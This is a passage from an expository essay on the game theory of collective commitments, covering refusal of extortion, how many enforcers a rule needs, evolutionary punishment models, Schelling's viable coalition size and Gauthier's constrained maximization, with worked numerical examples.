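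If joining has an ongoing cost, the same pressure can leave everyone worse off. If the binding costs 7 to maintain over the same period, a shop has no reason to join when there are no adopters, because it loses only 5 on average. But once 29 shops have joined for whatever reason, the others lose slightly over 7 each, so joining is cheaper. If they all join, each shop pays 7 to avoid the racket, which is 2 more than it lost on average when no shop had joined.

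This arithmetic assumes that the racketeer always finds a replacement for a target he gives up. Evidence on car theft suggests this assumption is too pessimistic. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied new Ford models sold with Lojack in four Mexican states. Ford dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which ones to avoid. Using insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004, he estimated that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%.

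Thefts of protected cars fell by an average of 119 a year, but thefts of the same models rose by 22 in states where Ford didn't install the device, so about 18% of the reduction reappeared elsewhere. There was no clear sign that thieves had switched to other models. This would make sense if many of them were stealing for parts, since a thief with a buyer for parts from a certain Ford model has to steal that model. The people harmed were the owners of the closest substitutes, who may have lived in another state.

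This estimate is reliable only if it correctly accounts for other changes in theft over those years, but it suggests that most of the deterred thefts didn't move elsewhere. Refused demands may be more likely to move to other targets, because money from one shop is as good as money from another.

In the American case, thieves couldn't tell which cars had the device, so most of the benefit went to strangers. NBER reports an estimate that the owner and the insurer received less than 10% of that benefit. A visible binding gives agents a good reason to adopt it and can make those who don't worse off. Agents have much less reason to adopt a hidden one, because it also protects people who haven't adopted it.

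### A threatener that follows a script

This all assumes that the threatener notices who its targets are. One commenter on *Blackmail, continued* doubted that prosecutors do. In this view, a typical prosecutor behaves like a short computer program that threatens many charges, convicts on reasonable terms if the accused pleads guilty, and otherwise goes for the maximum. A defendant's signals make no difference because the program never reads them. If so, an adopter suffers the full harm even if everyone in the courthouse knows that he will never give in.

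Someone replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, or because superiors who care whether it works reward them for following it, so the script could change if it stopped working. The original commenter accepted this but pointed out that a minority of refusers won't stop it from working. Prosecutors would care about signals only if most defendants signaled credibly or if severity noticeably hurt the prosecutors themselves.

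One commenter argued that the courts are already overloaded, that perhaps 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, and that the courts could not possibly handle ten or twenty times as many trials. The other replied that once a defendant insists on a trial, the prosecutor has to prepare a case anyway, and pursuing many charges takes little more work than pursuing a few.

Both points may well be right, and together they are bad for a lone refuser. A refusal burdens the prosecutor with a trial, but punishing it severely adds almost nothing to that burden. P in the formula above is then close to zero, so making an example is worthwhile if it keeps even one other defendant from going to trial. Because trials are such a burden, prosecutors have even more reason to discourage refusals, unless so many defendants refuse together that the courts can't try them all.

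Refusers have a better chance if somebody eventually reviews the script, but they have to survive until the review. The racket in the earlier example collects 10 a month from each target that pays, and its only cost is the 5 it spends on each punishment. If its collectors follow a fixed script that their boss reviews once a year, then with 700 refusers among 1,000 targets, the racket loses 500 a month, and the boss has good reason to end it at the first review. By then each refuser has lost 240, compared with 120 for a target that paid, and needs another year without demands to make up the difference. With 10 refusers among 1,010 targets, the racket makes 9,950 a month, and the boss sees nothing wrong with the script.

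## How many enforcers does a rule need?

A racketeer who burns down the shops of people who won't pay is enforcing a rule, and so is a village that fines anyone who grazes too many cattle on the common. The racketeer can cover the expense of enforcement out of what he collects, but villagers who commit to fining violators have to bear it themselves. The size of that burden depends on how many villagers make the commitment.

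Suppose a rule applies to 100 agents. An agent that breaks it gains G. Each enforcer obeys the rule and fines every violator F, and each fine costs the enforcer 1. With m enforcers, a violator gains G and loses m × F, so breaking the rule stops paying once

m ≥ G / F

Let G be 12 and F be 3, and suppose that agents obey when they have nothing to gain by breaking the rule.

| Enforcers | Violator's gain after fines | Violators | Fines each enforcer pays for |
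|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 3 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three enforcers each lose 97 by fining the other agents and 12 by obeying the rule, and nobody else changes their behaviour. When a fourth joins, the other 96 agents obey, so the enforcers have nobody left to fine.

The threshold here is a fixed number of enforcers, not a share of the population. Four would be enough in a town of 10,000, whereas with the earlier figures a refusal binding needs 60% of the targets, however many there are. But a group that is too small suffers more in a larger town. In the town of 10,000, three enforcers would each have to pay for 9,997 fines.

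The change is less sudden if some agents gain more than others from breaking the rule. If their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 24, each enforcer deters another eighth of the population, and it takes eight to deter everyone. Four enforcers would deter half of the others, and each enforcer would still pay for 48 fines.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested a game much like this one on groups of ten students. In each of ten rounds, a student could put up to 50 cents into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A student who kept the 50 cents lost only 10 cents from their share of the fund, and so gained 40 cents. Each student who chose to punish fined every low contributor 10 cents, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain. Each group then wrote advice for the next group.

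Many students punished when it was free. In one series where it cost 1 cent a round, punishment died out within a few groups and then recovered. Over the last seven groups, an average of five students punished, slightly more than the four needed. The experiment is weaker evidence that fines caused people to contribute, because contributions were high from the start when punishing was free, and students could also send anonymous messages urging each other to contribute.

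### Too many violators to fine

Four enforcers could hardly fine 9,996 people. Suppose instead that each can impose only ten fines per period and chooses violators at random. With m enforcers and v violators, the average fine is

10 × 3 × m / v

Four enforcers among 96 violators then impose an average fine of 1.25, about a tenth of what a violator gains. It takes 29 enforcers to bring the average up to 12. In general, if each enforcer can impose K fines, enforcers must make up at least G / (G + KF) of the population, which is 28.6% here. When capacity is limited, the requirement is therefore again a share of the population rather than a fixed number. If the population grows and the number of enforcers doesn't, the average fine falls quickly.

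| Population | Average fine with 29 enforcers | Enforcers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 | 29 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 58 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 286 |

A rule that everyone already obeys needs far fewer enforcers. A lone violator among 100 agents would be fined by all four enforcers and lose 12. The four can impose 40 fines in total, enough to make ten violators lose 12 each. If eleven agents break the rule together, their average loss falls to 10.9, and others gain by joining them.

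In *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment*, Johnson (2015) found the same gap in simulations of 200 players, roughly the number of countries in the world. Cooperators in his model divide a fixed capacity to punish among all the defectors, the players who don't cooperate. Cooperation lasted under almost all the settings he tried when everyone began by cooperating, but it took much more punishment to establish when everyone began by defecting. Johnson compares this to corruption, which is fairly easy to keep out of an honest society but very hard to remove once most people are corrupt.

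*Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) describes a similar tipping point in a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone. Cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators starts above a threshold, which is higher when punishers give up more of their own payoff to punish.

### Working down a list

Johnson's solution is to punish only some of the violators, in an order that everyone knows. Suppose the four enforcers publish a list of the other 96 agents and fine only the first ten violators on it. The first ten agents on the list would each lose 12, so they start to obey. The next ten are then the first violators on the list, so they start to obey too, and after ten rounds everyone obeys.

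Even if each agent breaks the rule once before giving in, each enforcer imposes only 96 fines in total. If the enforcers had chosen violators at random, each would have imposed 100 fines over the same ten rounds without changing any agent's behavior. If the agents on the list can work this out in advance, the enforcers may not need to impose any fines. The first ten will obey, so the next ten know they would be at the front and obey too, and so on down the list.

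Even a single enforcer could be enough if it is allowed to fine the same violator several times. With ten fines, it can take 12 from each of two violators per round, so it needs 50 rounds to fine the other 99 agents that much.

Johnson simulated two versions. In the "single file" version, players stand in order from the most to the least willing to cooperate, and a defector can be punished only if the player immediately ahead is cooperating. In the "groups" version, which he ran with groups of ten, defectors in one group can be punished once 80% of the group ahead cooperates. Players who switch to cooperating then help punish defectors, so the total capacity to punish grows, but he found that the method also works if this capacity stays constant.

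In about 12% of the settings, single file could not bring about cooperation, even though cooperation could last once everyone had started. With groups, this share fell to a little over 3%. One likely reason is that one stubborn player can hold up a single file, while a group of ten can contain two such players without stopping the next group. The same problem could arise with the list of 96. If the ten agents at the front each gain 20 by breaking the rule, a fine of 12 won't stop them, and they use up all the enforcers' capacity, so everyone behind them goes unpunished.

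The enforcers therefore need some idea of who will give in most easily. They don't need to know exactly, since both versions still worked fairly well after Johnson moved a quarter of the players to random places and added errors to his measure of their willingness.

The agents at the front of the order also have reason to complain, because they must give up their gains first. Johnson acknowledges some evidence from laboratory experiments that unfair or inconsistent punishment fails. He replies that only the punishers have to agree on the order, and that an objective measure such as income per person might make it acceptable. Agents who want to cooperate might be happy to go early, and reluctant ones might accept a late place because they would have to act only after nearly everyone else had.

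*Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes a similar idea in policing, Mark Kleiman's "dynamic concentration". The authorities warn potential offenders, then respond quickly and heavily to a few violators. The others come to expect the same treatment if they offend, and offences can fall to a level the police can handle.

### Waiting until enough will join

When there are too few enforcers, they can also avoid the burden of punishing by waiting until there are more. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) presents an evolutionary model of this, in which a large population is divided into groups of 18. Some members are punishers, who correspond to the adopters of an enforcement binding, and the rest are nonpunishers.

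Take the cost of cooperating as 1. Each act of cooperation produces a total benefit of 2 (or 4 in another version), which the group shares equally. A group's first period has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays 1.5 to signal that it is willing to punish.
2. If a punisher sees at least a certain number of others signal, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, as nonpunishers do.
3. If enough members signaled, the punishers jointly punish everyone who defected, and each defector loses 1.5. Otherwise the punishers do nothing.

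No one signals in later periods. If the punishers punished the last defection, both types cooperate, though they lapse one time in ten. A group lasts 25 periods on average.

Someone who punishes alone loses 1.5, as much as someone who is punished. If several members punish together, each loses 1.5 divided by the square of their number, so four punishers lose about 0.09 each and 0.375 in total. Boyd and colleagues justify this by treating punishment as a fight in which a punisher gets hurt only if the target resists successfully, which is less likely the more punishers there are.

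Whether punishment is worthwhile depends heavily on the number of punishers. A group of 18 has about 1.8 lapses per period. When the benefit of cooperation is 2, each member of a cooperating group gains about 0.75 per period. A lone punisher would lose about 2.7 per period by punishing lapses, so it would be better off without cooperation. Four punishers would each lose about 0.17.

In the model, a type becomes more common if its members do better than average. Punishers do better than nonpunishers only in groups that have exactly as many punishers as the quorum requires. If a group has fewer, signaling puts them at a disadvantage and achieves nothing, and if it has more, any one of them could have left the punishing to the others. The population therefore either settles at a mixture of the two types or loses all its punishers.

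When groups form at random and the benefit is 2, punishers and non-punishers can coexist in the long run only if each punisher waits for at least three others before acting. A larger quorum leads to more punishers in the end, but it also requires more at the start for their numbers to grow. Whenever the two types coexist in the long run, the population is better off on average than without punishers. These results depend on punishers spending less in total when they act together. If four punishers spent as much in total as one, punishment could last only with large quorums.

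### How rare enforcers get started

The quorum protects punishers when there are too few of them, but it doesn't help them multiply. When punishers are rare and groups form at random, a punisher is almost always the only one in its group, so signaling lowers its payoff by 1.5 and brings no benefit.

Boyd and colleagues therefore let members of the same type meet slightly more often than they would by chance, as happens when groups contain some relatives. They set relatedness at 0.07, roughly the average in human foraging groups. Each of the other 17 members of a punisher's group then has about a 7% chance of being a punisher too, however rare punishers are in the population. A rare punisher that waits for three others will find them in about one group in nine. With a benefit of 4, cooperation in that group raises its payoff by about 55, while signalling in all nine groups lowers it by only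 13.5.

With this benefit, punishers in the simulations spread from very small numbers if they wait for one, two or three others before punishing. With a benefit of 2, rare punishers can't spread. A group in which at least four of the 18 members punish gets about two thirds of the gains that the best larger quorums would bring.

In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, Boyd and Schonmann (2019) criticize how the 2010 model, which Boyd worked on, forms groups. Relatives come in clusters, so a group with one punisher is more likely to have several. The 2010 model therefore underestimates, sometimes badly, how easily rare punishers can spread. At the same relatedness, the approximation Boyd and Schonmann suggest gives about the same chance of finding three other punishers as the 2010 model, roughly 12%, but it raises the chance of finding at least eight from about 8 in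 a million to 4 in 10,000. The correction matters mostly for large quorums, though these remain very hard to reach.

An earlier paper, *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), modeled enforcers who punish whether or not anyone else does. Their burden is heavy when they are rare but lightens as they become common, because fewer defectors are left to punish. A modest advantage for groups with many enforcers can then make up for the remaining burden. This explains how enforcement might last, but it leaves the first enforcers alone among many defectors, a problem the 2010 model addresses by having them hold back.

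There is some evidence that competition between groups encourages enforcement. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors in their own group more when the group was competing with another, while punishment of cooperators didn't change. This supports one prediction of the group account, but it can't show that punishment evolved that way.

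### Leaving the work to others

One would expect second-order free riders, who obey the rule but leave others to enforce it, to replace the enforcers.

Boyd and colleagues test this by adding members who believe the signal and cooperate from the first period but never punish. These members do better than the original nonpunishers and replace them, yet the share of punishers hardly changes. In a group with exactly enough punishers to sustain cooperation, a punisher that stopped would end cooperation in the whole group, so it does better by continuing.

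The same reasoning applies to the four enforcers among 100 agents. If one quits, the other three face 97 violators. If there were five enforcers, one could quit without any effect. The reply is convincing for small groups where people can count the enforcers, but less so for a large population where each enforcer might assume there are plenty of others.

A member could also signal and then not punish, hoping to prompt the others to do so. Such a liar gains by avoiding punishment in the first period, since it cooperates then and a nonpunisher does not. Boyd and colleagues show that lying doesn't benefit a member if sending the signal harms it by more than this gain, and a signal as harmful as being punished is enough. The scheme depends on this harm because, if signalling were harmless, liars could fill the quorum and leave the real enforcers to act with too little help.

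### Enforcers who live near each other

Second-order free riders also do worse when agents deal mostly with their neighbours. In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013), players sit on a grid, belong to overlapping groups of five, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Enforcers and second-order free riders end up in separate patches, each bordered by defectors. The second-order free riders then have no enforcers nearby to protect them, and the patch that better resists the defectors takes over.

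The model includes unconditional enforcers, who always impose the full fine, and conditional enforcers, who fine in proportion to the number of enforcers in their group. A conditional enforcer who is the only enforcer in the group fines and spends a quarter as much as an unconditional one. Conditional enforcers can survive at lower maximum fines, and they generally do better when enforcers must spend a lot to punish, while always imposing the full fine works better when they can spend little.

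Conditional enforcers benefit from having some defectors among them. Narrow lines of defectors run through their territory, and when these defectors start to spread, the local supply of public goods drops so sharply that nobody wants to copy them. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) likewise describes a model in which surviving defectors protect cooperation from other kinds of free riders.

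More recent work on the same kind of grid supports concentrating fines where they are likely to succeed. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, added enforcers who double both the fine and what they spend to impose it in groups where at least half of the members already cooperate. Defectors died out at fines about 15% lower than when the enforcers instead doubled the fine where defectors were in the majority. Enforcers who double the fine in cooperative groups waste little in areas full of defectors and punish hardest along the edges of cooperative areas. This is similar to how Johnson's punishers work down a list, but these enforcers don't need a list.

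All these results come from simulated players who copy their neighbours. Agents who share a commitment but are spread across a large market or a continent may not have neighbourhoods of this kind.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

A community can also collect money for enforcement beforehand, as with a tax that pays for the police. Members then pay whether or not anyone breaks the rule, but second-order free riders are easy to spot because they haven't paid.

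*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) models a punishment fund among players on a grid. Enforcers pay 1 into the fund. Defectors pay a fine, and free riders, who cooperate but don't pay into the fund, pay a smaller one, for example half as much. At half, paying into the fund is cheaper than staying out only if the full fine is more than 2. When Perc set the full fine at 1.99, the free riders eliminated the enforcers, and at 2.01 the enforcers eliminated the free riders.

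In this model the fund can cover its expenses only after the second-order free riders, who obey the rule but won't pay to enforce it, have disappeared. Under some conditions it stays solvent even when up to half the population are defectors. Perc concludes that second-order free riders are a greater danger to enforcement than people who break the rule. However, the model imposes fines even when the fund is empty, so it leaves out the limited capacity to enforce its rules that a real institution would have while it was still small.

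*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) reports simulations in which an institution that punishes only defectors does better than one that also penalizes individual enforcers, but still only slows the decline of cooperation. Less than a third of the initial cooperators remain. An outside institution may therefore not be enough under bad conditions, though this result applies only to the range of settings simulated.

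Penalizing people who are lenient with violators can also lead enforcers to punish each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) studies players who can see each other's strategies and decide whether to share with one another or take. One type takes from anyone who would share with a defector, including generous players who share with everyone. Another type protects those generous players by taking from anyone who takes from them, so it punishes the first type for what that type regards as enforcement. Either policy can keep cooperation stable among players who share conditionally, but followers of the two policies would penalize each other.

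### When fines hit the wrong people

A fine deters only to the extent that violators are more likely to receive it than agents who obey. Suppose each enforcer, through error or spite, also fines obedient agents a quarter of the time. Breaking the rule adds only 2.25 to an agent's expected fines from each enforcer, instead of 3, so it takes six enforcers to deter a violation that gains the agent 12. If enforcers fine obedient agents half the time, it takes eight.

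Recruiting more enforcers by paying them may make this worse. In an experiment with 950 participants, *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with another. A third player could fine the first $5 or $10, whichever choice the first made. In some versions, the first player knew that the third would receive a bonus for fining them. Paying the third player made cooperation less stable. A bonus for every fine gives the enforcer a reason to fine everyone, and a player who expects a fine either way may as well keep the $20.

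Some people also punish cooperators without being paid. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarizes experiments with sixteen groups in which this was widespread. In some groups it cancelled the entire increase in cooperation that punishment had produced, and it tended to be more severe where the rule of law and civic norms were weaker.

The same summary reports that when violators can retaliate, cooperators become less willing to punish them, and cooperation breaks down. Johnson's model doesn't include retaliation. In the example with 100 agents, suppose each violator retaliates against every enforcer that fines it, and the enforcer loses another 2 each time. Three enforcers would then lose 291 each instead of 97. Four enforcers would still make everyone obey and lose nothing, but the first three have much more reason to wait for a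 fourth before they fine anyone.

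## When does restraint pay in a population that is mostly unrestrained?

A commitment to restraint, such as a pledge to catch fewer fish, requires its adopters to give something up every season, whereas enforcers no longer have to impose fines once everyone obeys. Much of the benefit of restraint may go to others who have promised nothing. Adopters are better off only if they gain more from one another's restraint than they give up.

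### The smallest group that gains

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied situations in which each member of a population either joins in some restraint or stays out. He extends the prisoner's dilemma to many people with four conditions:

1. Everyone has the same two options and the same payoffs.
2. Staying out is better for each person, whatever the others do.
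3. Whichever option a person picks, that person does better the more of the others restrain themselves.
4. There is some number k, greater than 1, such that k or more people who restrain themselves while nobody else does are better off than if nobody had. Fewer than k are not.

This k is the viable size. Suppose 100 boats fish a lake. Each boat that switches to wider-mesh nets loses 95 a year, but the switch lets more young fish survive, which raises every boat's yearly income, including its own, by 10.

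| Boats that have switched | Each of them gains | Each other boat gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −45 | 50 |
| 9 | −5 | 90 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 50 | 405 | 500 |
| 100 | 905 | – |

Switching always leaves a boat 85 worse off, because it loses 95 and gets back 10. Yet ten boats that switch together each gain 5, even if the other 90 carry on as before, so k is 10.

Schelling plots what each person gets against the number of people who restrain themselves, with one curve for restrained people and one for unrestrained people. The unrestrained curve starts at zero and rises. The restrained curve starts below zero and crosses zero at k, but always stays below the unrestrained curve.

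In this example, joining is never attractive to an individual boat, even when k or more others have joined. When ten boats have switched, any one of them could go back to its old nets and get 90 instead of 5. The ten are therefore not a stable coalition, even though they are better off than if nobody had switched.

The curves can have other shapes. Suppose the fish recover fully once 50 boats switch, so further switches add nothing. The boats then gain a total of 45,250 if 50 switch but only 40,500 if all of them do, and somebody has to decide which 50 make the sacrifice. Schelling's example is smallpox vaccination. He imagines health officials announcing that ideally two thirds of the population should be vaccinated, and that once two thirds are, a person is better off without the vaccine. He then asks what parents would choose for their children.

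A first group can also be so large that the remaining boats have no reason to form a second. If 30 boats have switched, each of the other 70 gains 300, and 20 of them could raise this to 405 by switching together. But if 45 have switched, each of the others already gains 450, which is more than any of them could get by switching.

How much an agent loses by showing restraint may depend on whether the restraint is voluntary or required. Most hockey players of the time went without helmets, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull gave vanity as one reason. A player who wears a helmet on his own may look cowardly. Schelling notes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet, because the league requires it. If, for a similar reason, the loss from switching nets were 45 instead of 95, k would fall from 10 to 5.

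### A number, a share or a remainder

On a lake with 1,000 boats, ten might still be enough. It might instead take 100, which is the same share as before, or 910, which leaves the same 90 outsiders. Schelling asks whether k itself matters, or the share k/n (where n is the population size), or n − k, the number of outsiders the group can tolerate. He answers that it depends on the situation, and most of his examples involve ships. The figures for the harbour below are his.

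- A lighthouse costs 1,000 a year and is worth 51 to each shipowner. Twenty owners can pay 50 each and come out slightly ahead, however many others use the light for free.
- Ships carry emergency equipment that is useful only if the next ship to pass also has it. The equipment pays for itself once a quarter of all ships carry it.
- The whales in some ocean can survive the loss of 2,000 a year, and an unrestrained ship takes 100. If 20 ships are unrestrained, they take everything, and the others gain nothing by holding back, however many they are. If restraint is worthwhile only when at least 500 whales are left to share, no more than 15 ships can stay outside.
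- More than 40 vessels at a time will clog a harbour. Owners who join a scheme sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 members put out 30 vessels at a time, and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40.

| Owners | Lighthouse | Emergency equipment | Whales | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 65 | 60 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 85 | 90 |
| 120 | 20 | 30 | 105 | 120 |

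Each entry is the number of owners who must take part. In the harbour, this number rises faster than the population. Everyone has to join when there are 120 owners, and even full participation isn't enough when there are 121.

The number of owners needed to pay for the light can also fall. If more ships mean more danger of collision, the light becomes more valuable to each owner. If that value doubles to 102, ten owners could pay for it.

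A small group can therefore build a lighthouse among any number of free riders, but it can't save the whales if others keep hunting them. Restraint achieves least where outsiders can keep arriving, as in Schelling's example of a turnpike with an unlimited supply of drivers. However many people agree to drive less, others take their place and the road stays just as full.

The bindings in earlier sections differ in the same way. Refusing a threatener that can't identify adopters works only if a certain share of the targets refuse, just as the emergency equipment requires a certain share of people to adopt it. Four enforcers with unlimited capacity to fine are enough in a town of any size, just as a fixed number of owners is enough to pay for the lighthouse.

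As the group grows, the temptation to stay outside shrinks in the lighthouse case, because 20 members pay 50 each and 100 members would pay only 10 each. In the whaling case it grows, because the more other ships hold back, the more an unrestrained ship can catch.

### Restraint only towards the like-minded

In all these examples, outsiders enjoy the benefits of other people's restraint. A small group could do much better if its members held back only when dealing with one another. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a disposition of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and called it *constrained maximization*. According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, a constrained maximizer does its part in the arrangement that the parties would have agreed to in a rational bargain, provided it is assured that the others will do theirs. Otherwise it looks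 after its own interests, as Gauthier's *straightforward maximizers* always do.

Here the agents that adopt the commitment are constrained maximizers, and they meet other agents in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, u'' if both cooperate, u' if neither cooperates, and 0 if its partner exploits it.

If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, adopters do at least as well as non-adopters. They get u'' from one another and u' from non-adopters, while non-adopters always get u'. Restraint then pays even if there are only two adopters among a million agents, as long as they sometimes meet. Like the members of Schelling's cult of people who keep their word, adopters need other people to know who they are.

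Gauthier called such agents *transparent*, but he thought real people were at best *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition with more than guesswork but without certainty (definition quoted in Haji, 1989, *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*). Translucent adopters will sometimes fail to recognize one another and sometimes trust the wrong people.

Gauthier's calculation for translucent agents uses three quantities:

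- r is the share of adopters in the population.
- p is the chance that two adopters who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a non-adopter who meets an adopter manages to exploit it.

In every other case, neither side cooperates and both get u'. An adopter's baseline payoff is therefore u'. With probability r, it meets another adopter, and they then cooperate with probability p, which adds u'' − u'. With probability 1 − r, it meets a non-adopter, and it then gets 0 instead of u' with probability q.

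Adopter's average = u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A non-adopter also starts from u'. It gains 1 − u' whenever it meets an adopter and succeeds in exploiting it.

Non-adopter's average = u' + rq(1 − u')

The adopter does better if rp(u'' − u') is greater than rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u' / (r(u'' − u'))

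The first term on the right reflects what a non-adopter can gain by exploiting adopters, and doesn't depend on the number of adopters. The second reflects what adopters lose to non-adopters, and becomes very large when adopters are rare.

With u'' = 2/3 and u' = 1/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of adopters | p/q must exceed | If p is 90%, q must be below |
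|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 2 | 45% |
| Half | 3 | 30% |
| One in ten | 11 | 8.2% |
| One in a hundred | 101 | 0.9% |

When one agent in a hundred is an adopter, an adopter meets 99 non-adopters for every fellow adopter. It gains 1/3 each time it recognizes a fellow adopter and loses 1/3 each time it mistakenly trusts a non-adopter, so a single mistake in those 99 meetings cancels the gain from recognizing the one adopter.

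### When the curves cross

The condition also gives a threshold share for a given level of identification. With these payoffs, adopting is worthwhile if r is greater than 1/(p/q − 1). If p is 90% and q is 10%, p/q is 9 and the threshold is one eighth, or 12.5%.

| Share of adopters | Adopter's average | Non-adopter's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 12.5% | 0.342 | 0.342 |
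| 50% | 0.467 | 0.367 |
| Nearly all | 0.633 | 0.400 |

With no adopters, everyone would get 0.333. Adopters get back to this level when they make up 10% of the population, so any larger share is viable in Schelling's sense, but non-adopters still do better until the share reaches 12.5%. Above that, adopters do better, and their lead grows as more agents join. On Schelling's diagram, the curves for adopters and non-adopters cross at 12.5%. In the fishing boat example they never cross, because boats that don't hold back can catch the protected fish just as easily as boats that do.

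Schelling thought the more important division among such problems was whether people who have reached the better outcome will stay there on their own or need coercion, a contract or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Constrained maximization turns a problem that needs such measures into one where people stay at the better outcome on their own, because each adopter makes its cooperation conditional on that of others.

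Better identification lowers the threshold quickly. If q falls from 10% to 5%, the threshold falls from 12.5% to 5.9%, and if q falls to 1%, the threshold falls to 1.1%. But if p is no more than twice q, adopting is never worthwhile, even when nearly everyone else has adopted.

The p/q that adopters need also depends on the payoffs. Both terms of the condition have u'' − u' in the denominator, so halving what two agents gain by cooperating doubles the required ratio. If u'' is 1/2 instead of 2/3, adopters who make up a tenth of the population need a p/q above 22. If mutual defection is as bad as being exploited, u' is 0 and the second term disappears, because adopters lose nothing by trusting the wrong partner. The ratio they need then doesn't depend on how rare they are.

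All this assumes that agents meet at random. If adopters make up 1% of the population but 10% of their meetings are with one another, the p/q they need falls from 101 to about 9. In the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, rare punishers had the same advantage when relatives lived together.

An adopter also has to be able to read its partner. Other people's ability to read the adopter is not enough, as a related model by Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, makes clear. A player who cooperates pays c to give the other player b. The player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and believes that if it decides to defect, the other will notice with probability α and defect as well. Cooperating then brings βb − c on average and defecting brings (1 − α)βb, so the player should cooperate if

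αβb ≥ c

In the example above, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1/3 and raises its partner's by 2/3. The condition becomes αβ ≥ 1/2, so even if the other player always notices a planned defection, at least half of the players an agent meets must be cooperative. This agent can't choose whom to cooperate with, so it loses c in every encounter, and in a mostly unrestrained population that loss outweighs its gains.

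### Does anyone choose the share?

Gauthier treats r as given in his calculation. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation therefore applies only to a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules. If the others are rational too, they are choosing their dispositions at the same time, and r depends on what they choose. Franssen concludes that two rational actors who face each other will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

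The example with p at 90% and q at 10% shows some of the difficulty. Suppose two agents each choose a disposition and then meet.

| | Other adopts | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopts** | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| **Does not** | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33 |

This is an assurance game. Each agent should adopt if it thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to do so. The threshold is the same as before, but r is now an expectation. Even with this low threshold, if each believes the other will remain a straightforward maximizer, both are right not to adopt, and Gauthier's condition gives them no reason to expect otherwise. Roh (2005), in *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?*, likewise argues that rational agents would not necessarily choose this disposition.

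Franssen also corrects a simplification in the formula, which assumes that two adopters either recognize each other or both defect. One adopter might instead trust the other without being trusted, and get 0 while the other gets 1. With the payoffs used here, this helps adopters as a group, because the two average 1/2, more than the u' = 1/3 each would get if both defected. It would hurt them if u' were above 1/2.

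The main objection has a fairly good reply. Gauthier says that the individual chooses while "taking others' dispositions as fixed", in a passage that Sugden quotes. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, adds that a policy affects how one deals with others, but one need not choose it while dealing with them. Someone who moves to a new town can see roughly how honest people are and then decide how to live there, since one newcomer hardly changes r. Capraro and Halpern's players do something similar when they base β on past experience, without asking whether the people they meet are rational.

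On this reading, Franssen's special case is common. But the reply works only where a population already exists to observe and enough of its members are restrained. Gauthier accepts this limit, writing that being a constrained maximizer would not be advantageous in a world of "Fooles", Hobbes's name for people who doubt that keeping agreements is always rational.

Sugden thinks Gauthier's argument is best understood as practical advice. On this reading, the advice is good for each person in the world as it is, it becomes better as more people follow it, and everyone does better if everyone follows it than if nobody does. The second and third claims hold in the example above. The first depends on how many people are restrained and how well they can recognize one another, and Gauthier only speculates informally about both. Even if the advice is good in a world that is already fairly honest,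 that doesn't explain how a world of Fooles could become fairly honest. For that to happen, a restrained minority would have to convert outsiders while its members were still losing by their restraint.

On Haji's reading, the argument needs more than this. He suggests that if the players choose their dispositions independently, the usual reasoning still favours straightforward maximization. In his example, mutual cooperation is worth 9, mutual defection 1, and exploiting a partner 10. But if each player is 99% likely to choose the same disposition as the other, constrained maximization is worth 8.91 on average and straightforward maximization 1.09.

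Such a link would help, but Gauthier's condition doesn't require it. In the formula, r is the same whichever disposition an agent chooses. The choice changes how existing adopters treat the agent, because they can partly see its disposition.

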